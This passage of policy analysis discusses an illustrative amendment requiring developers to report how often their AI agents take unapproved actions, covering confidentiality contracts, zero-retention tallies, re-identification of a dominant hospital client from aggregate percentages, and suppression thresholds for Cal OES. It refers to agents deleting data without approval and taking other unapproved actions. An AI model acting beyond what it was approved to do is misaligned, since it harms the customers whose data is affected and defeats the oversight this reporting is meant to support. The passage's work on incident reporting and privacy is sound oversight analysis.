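Business contracts typically require a developer to keep a customer's data confidential but allow disclosures that the law compels, so a new reporting duty would fit within that exception. Some customers pay for the developer not to keep their prompts or results at all. The developer can still add one to a tally whenever an agent deletes data without approval, and store nothing about the data. The illustrative amendment's two-year record-keeping rule should therefore accept tallies for these customers, although an auditor could not check them against the original sessions.

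Totals protect individuals better than they protect large customers. Suppose a company sells a hospital agent to three clients, and one of them accounts for 9,000 of the 10,000 sessions in a quarter. The company reports that 45% of sessions, or 4,500, included an unapproved action. The two small clients account for at most 1,000 of these, so between 3,500 and 4,500 of the large client's sessions, or 39% to 50%, included one. Anyone who knows which hospital group is the large client can work out this range, which the group would want to keep private.

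Statistical agencies deal with this by withholding a figure when too few companies contribute to it or when one dominates. The illustrative amendment has a rule of this kind to protect developers but none to protect customers. The amendment could require Cal OES to withhold a product's percentage when the product has fewer than, say, ten customers or when one customer accounts for more than half the sessions. The company with two million sessions would almost certainly pass both tests.
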